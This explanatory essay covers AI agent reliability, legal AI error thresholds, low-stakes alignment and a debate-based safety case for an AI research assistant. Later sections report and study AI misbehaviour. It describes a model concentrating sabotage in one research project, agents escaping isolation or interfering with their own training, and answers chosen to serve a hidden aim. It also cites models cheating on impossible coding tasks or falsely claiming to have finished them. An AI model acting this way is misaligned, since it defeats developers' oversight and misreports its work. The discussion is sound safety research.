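An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it will fail on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

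To measure consistency, they take the share of runs that succeed on a task, s, and calculate

(2s − 1)²,

then average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Two agents can therefore both succeed 60% of the time and get opposite scores. If one always completes the same 60% of tasks, its owner can learn which jobs to give it. If the other succeeds three times in five on every task, its owner has to check everything.

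Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some failed when the same request was reworded. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they had not improved at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. That is a problem for the 50% condition, because an agent's confidence doesn't help a user much if it is about as high when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

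These findings are compatible with those of METR, which attributes longer horizons partly to greater reliability, because the two groups measure different things. An agent can complete more and longer tasks while remaining just as erratic on those near the limit of its ability. Very high accuracy would eventually make it consistent, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96 for consistency.

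Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good average behaviour can't hide rare disasters. The newest models broke the rules less often, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity, as expected loss does, but it counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. Deleting a company's database can cost thousands of times as much as a minor mistake, so a good score would not show that an agent is safe to use with live data.

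The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each, and it used a language model to judge violations. Developers have since released stronger models. The study's main recommendation is that the more an agent does without review, the more reliable it should have to be, and this doesn't depend on the exact scores. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when no one reviews its work.

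### A research memo and a court filing

In legal work, the acceptable error rate can vary by task even when the software only writes. James Bryan Williams, who works for the New York courts, proposes in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that users of legal AI set a separate error threshold for each task. For example, he accepts a different rate of invented citations in an exploratory research memo than in a brief filed in court.

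He gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how much the acceptable error rate could differ between a memo and a brief. Suppose each document has 20 citations and the tool invents 5% of them, or one per document. In a memo, the lawyer looks up the case, finds that it doesn't exist and loses $15 of time. In a brief, an invented case that reaches the judge costs $10,000 in penalties and lost trust. To keep the expected loss at $15 per document, the tool could invent no more than one citation in about 13,300. If the lawyer checked every citation and caught 98% of the fakes, the tool could invent up to one in about 270, though the checking would take time too.

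Williams argues that such thresholds need evidence of how often a tool makes errors, how serious they are, and how easily they are detected. There is little such evidence for legal work. Studies he cites found that general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and specialist tools 17–33%, but the models have changed since. The studies also didn't grade how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would notice them.

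Some errors are much easier to check for than others. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up in a legal database. Omissions are hard to spot, as they are in translations. If the tool leaves out a decision the court must follow, the lawyer has to repeat the research to find it.

New York's court system asks for careful review instead of setting a maximum error rate. A model rule in force since June 2026 lets judges require anyone who uses AI in a filing to review the filing and confirm that it contains no made-up cases. In a stricter policy for their own judges and staff, the courts call general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing. They treat translation tools as less sensitive, which is questionable given how badly such software translated hospital instructions into some languages.

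Where a judge adopts the model rule, it also applies to people without a lawyer, who are often the least able to check what an AI writes. Many of them have no better help, since low-income Americans get too little or no legal help for 92% of their civil legal problems. A flawed draft may still be better for them than no draft, but if it cites a case that doesn't exist, they have to answer for it in court.

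## Low-stakes alignment: when errors can be corrected by further training

A lawyer can correct a bad draft before filing it, and the developer can train the software on such mistakes so that it makes fewer of them. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have tried to work out when this kind of correction is enough.

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions." Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because nobody could then correct it.

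Researchers often split alignment into two problems: finding a good objective to train a system on, and making sure the system still pursues that objective in unfamiliar situations. Christiano wanted to work on the objective first, and assuming low stakes let him set the second problem aside. If a few mistakes hardly matter, the developer can wait for new situations to arise and train on them, instead of anticipating them all. He also reasoned that anyone who got stuck on this easier problem would also have got stuck on the full one.

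### How further training limits the total loss

The system makes a decision, and the developer scores it. Training makes high-scoring decisions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated system makes the next decision. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but its mistakes become training data.

Regret is the system's total shortfall against the best available policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Christiano compares the system with an aligned one of similar ability. He scores each decision by the best total result still attainable after it, assuming every later decision is right. If perfect decisions would produce a total of 100, a mistake that lowers the attainable total to 97 is a loss of 3, and a later one that lowers it to 95 is a loss of 2. Regret is the sum of these losses, in this case 5, so a system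 that learns to keep the loss from each decision small also keeps its regret small.

Christiano's goal is to keep regret below some constant times

ρk√T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can lose, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision can affect the system. Dividing by T gives a limit on the average loss, ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. The table takes the constant as 1 and assumes that no decision can lose more than $10.

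| Decisions made (T) | Limit on average loss, k = 1 | Limit on average loss, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 10 cents | No useful limit |
| 1 million | 1 cent | $1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 cents | 10 cents |

With a delay of 100 decisions, the formula gives no useful guarantee for the first 10,000 decisions, because its limit is no lower than the $10 that each decision could lose anyway.

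Mathematicians can prove such a limit for gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, only when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in). A neural network's loss isn't convex. Christiano argues that imperfect training would hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike, so comparing them should still work. That is plausible, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He also concedes that nobody can compute the scores exactly, since some decisions have effects that take years to appear.

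### When the guarantee fails

The argument depends on accurate feedback. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, but if scorers always prefer the same kind of wrong answer, more training makes the system better at producing it.

Training also has to correct errors before much harm accumulates. If an agent places 1,000 orders an hour and its developer retrains it once a day, it can place 24,000 bad orders before training corrects a new fault. If each bad order costs $10, the total loss is $240,000, even though no single order matters much.

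Conditions must not change too often, either. Suppose a system needs 100 decisions to adapt to each change and loses $10 on each of them. If conditions change every 10,000 decisions, adapting costs an average of 10 cents per decision. If they change every 200 decisions, the average is $5, and it stays there for as long as conditions keep changing that often.

The guarantee is worthless if a single decision can be catastrophic. If one decision can lose $10 million, ρ is $10 million, and the guarantee only limits the average loss over a million decisions to $10,000 each. A disaster that has already happened may also barely change the average, because a $10 million loss spread over 100 million decisions is only 10 cents each. If the disaster kills someone or leaves people unable to retrain the system, later good decisions can't make up for it.

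Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with guarantees of this kind essentially try every behaviour to see what works. They want the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, which is much harder than making the average chance per decision approach zero. Suppose the chance that decision number t causes a catastrophe is 1/(1,000√t). It starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls to 1 in a million by the millionth decision. The chances still add up to about 2, so the system has about a 14% chance (e^(−2)) of making all million decisions without a catastrophe.

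Their remedy is a mentor the system can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The system must also be able to apply the mentor's answers to similar cases. If a doctor says that a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1-millimetre spot probably is too. When the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the system can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of decisions. In general, though, Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system with a mentor can learn to do its job both safely and well.

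### An AI research assistant trained by debate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined whether a company could use the low-stakes argument for an AI that does AI research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting). Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, so the sketch mainly shows what researchers would have to find out.

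The imagined system is slightly better than people at research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it might spend 12 hours on a project that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

Developers may not be able to tell whether such a system's answers are right, so they train it by debate. Two AIs argue over an answer, and a model that imitates human judgement decides who is right, which determines their rewards. The developers hope that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, so that honest answers win. Debates continue while the system is in use, covering every answer and action, and the developers keep retraining it on the results. The company uses a finished paper only if it passes several debates in a row.

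Buhl and colleagues divide the case into four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate well.
2. A system that debates well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate from rising during use.
4. At that error rate, it can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 3 and 4 depend on low stakes. If one error could cause a disaster, retraining afterwards would come too late.

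The sketch allows for some errors that training never removes. If a share ε′ of decisions stays wrong, the limit on regret becomes a constant times

ρk√T + ρε′T.

With ρ at $10, k at 1 and ε′ at 1%, the first term is $10,000 after a million decisions and the second is $100,000. The average loss per decision can then stay near 10 cents indefinitely, just as a round robot vacuum misses the corners no matter how often it runs.

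To support claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging research takes at least Z bad actions, and that every error does as much harm as it can. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per project and 1% are bad, it will average ten bad actions per project. If errors are random, the chance of reaching Z is less than one in a million when Z is 30, but more than half when Z is ten. The case therefore depends heavily on the value of Z, which nobody has measured.

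UK AISI warned in its May 2025 research agenda that a capable model might choose where to make its errors. A model that behaved perfectly on 99 projects and sabotaged every action on the hundredth would still have an average error rate of 1%. The sketch therefore needs an error limit that holds within each project, and it needs the reset to stop the system from coordinating across projects.

Buhl and colleagues leave several other problems open. Human judges may share biases that a debater can exploit. A debater may win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Models might also avoid trying good strategies, such as pointing out each other's lies, so that training never rewards those strategies. The researchers had no reliable way to rule this out, and concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques".

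In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, one critic suspected the AIs would persuade someone to let them out. A member of the team agreed that claim 4 was the weakest part, partly because people might not maintain the precautions or the agent might interfere with its own training. The laboratories whose test agents reached real organisations in 2026 had also believed their environments were isolated. The team member was still hopeful that other controls could deal with these dangers for a time while debate caught subtler sabotage.

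### Small errors that add up

AI can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagined a world where safeguards spread every big change over thousands of days. He wrote that AI could still do great damage there if things got worse in "a thousand tiny pieces" that people couldn't understand.

*Unexploitable search* (2025), a post from AISI's alignment team, describes how this could happen in research. A company repeatedly asks an AI which experiments to run next. Each answer is sensible, but the AI never mentions a danger that the researchers have overlooked. Because many answers would earn a good score, the AI can choose among them to serve a hidden purpose, and training would not correct it.

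The team proposes a game to make such choices harder to exploit. One AI, Bob, secretly picks a test for "evil" answers, and another, Alice, answers a question. Alice wins if her answer passes. If it fails, Bob can win by producing an answer that passes and scores about as well. Since Alice doesn't know the test, she does best by varying her answers, which makes it hard for her to pursue one hidden aim across many questions.

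The post initially aims only to ensure that no more than half of the answers are bad. A critic objected that Bob could reverse his tests and punish Alice for being good, so the game might make an honest AI worse. The team replied that preventing answers from serving the same hidden aim would already help. The critic preferred to penalise answers that differ greatly from what a capable person would write, though this could also limit how far the AI's work surpasses a person's. Neither side had experimental results for the game.

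A reader who reviewed Christiano's post in hindsight thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. That may be reasonable for tasks whose results people can check, but it is much less convincing for alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing this research could produce a dangerously wrong safety assessment even if none of them were trying to deceive anyone.

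Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones they miss. Current models often make errors on hard tasks, though many are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion. In one example, an AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Using invented numbers, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in 10 million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers are wrong when it is, the chance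 that they are all wrong is at least one in 20.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but here the company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed them. Each paper is low-stakes because somebody can correct it later, but the decision to release a system is high-stakes and depends on all the papers. Bowkis and colleagues still consider continued training a promising way to keep a system's performance steady when conditions change. But they argue that it needs a reliable score, and human approval isn't reliable when people can't recognise the errors.

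Anthropic responded to this concern in August 2026 by describing automated researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each one tries to fix a single alignment failure in another model. It reads the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and repeats the process to improve the model's score on safety tests. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by an objective test rather than by fallible human judgment.

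This makes individual experiments easier to check, and a failed one wastes only half an hour of computing. But someone still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the hardest judgements in alignment research. If an honesty test misses one kind of lie, an automated researcher could raise the score for weeks without making that kind of lie less common.
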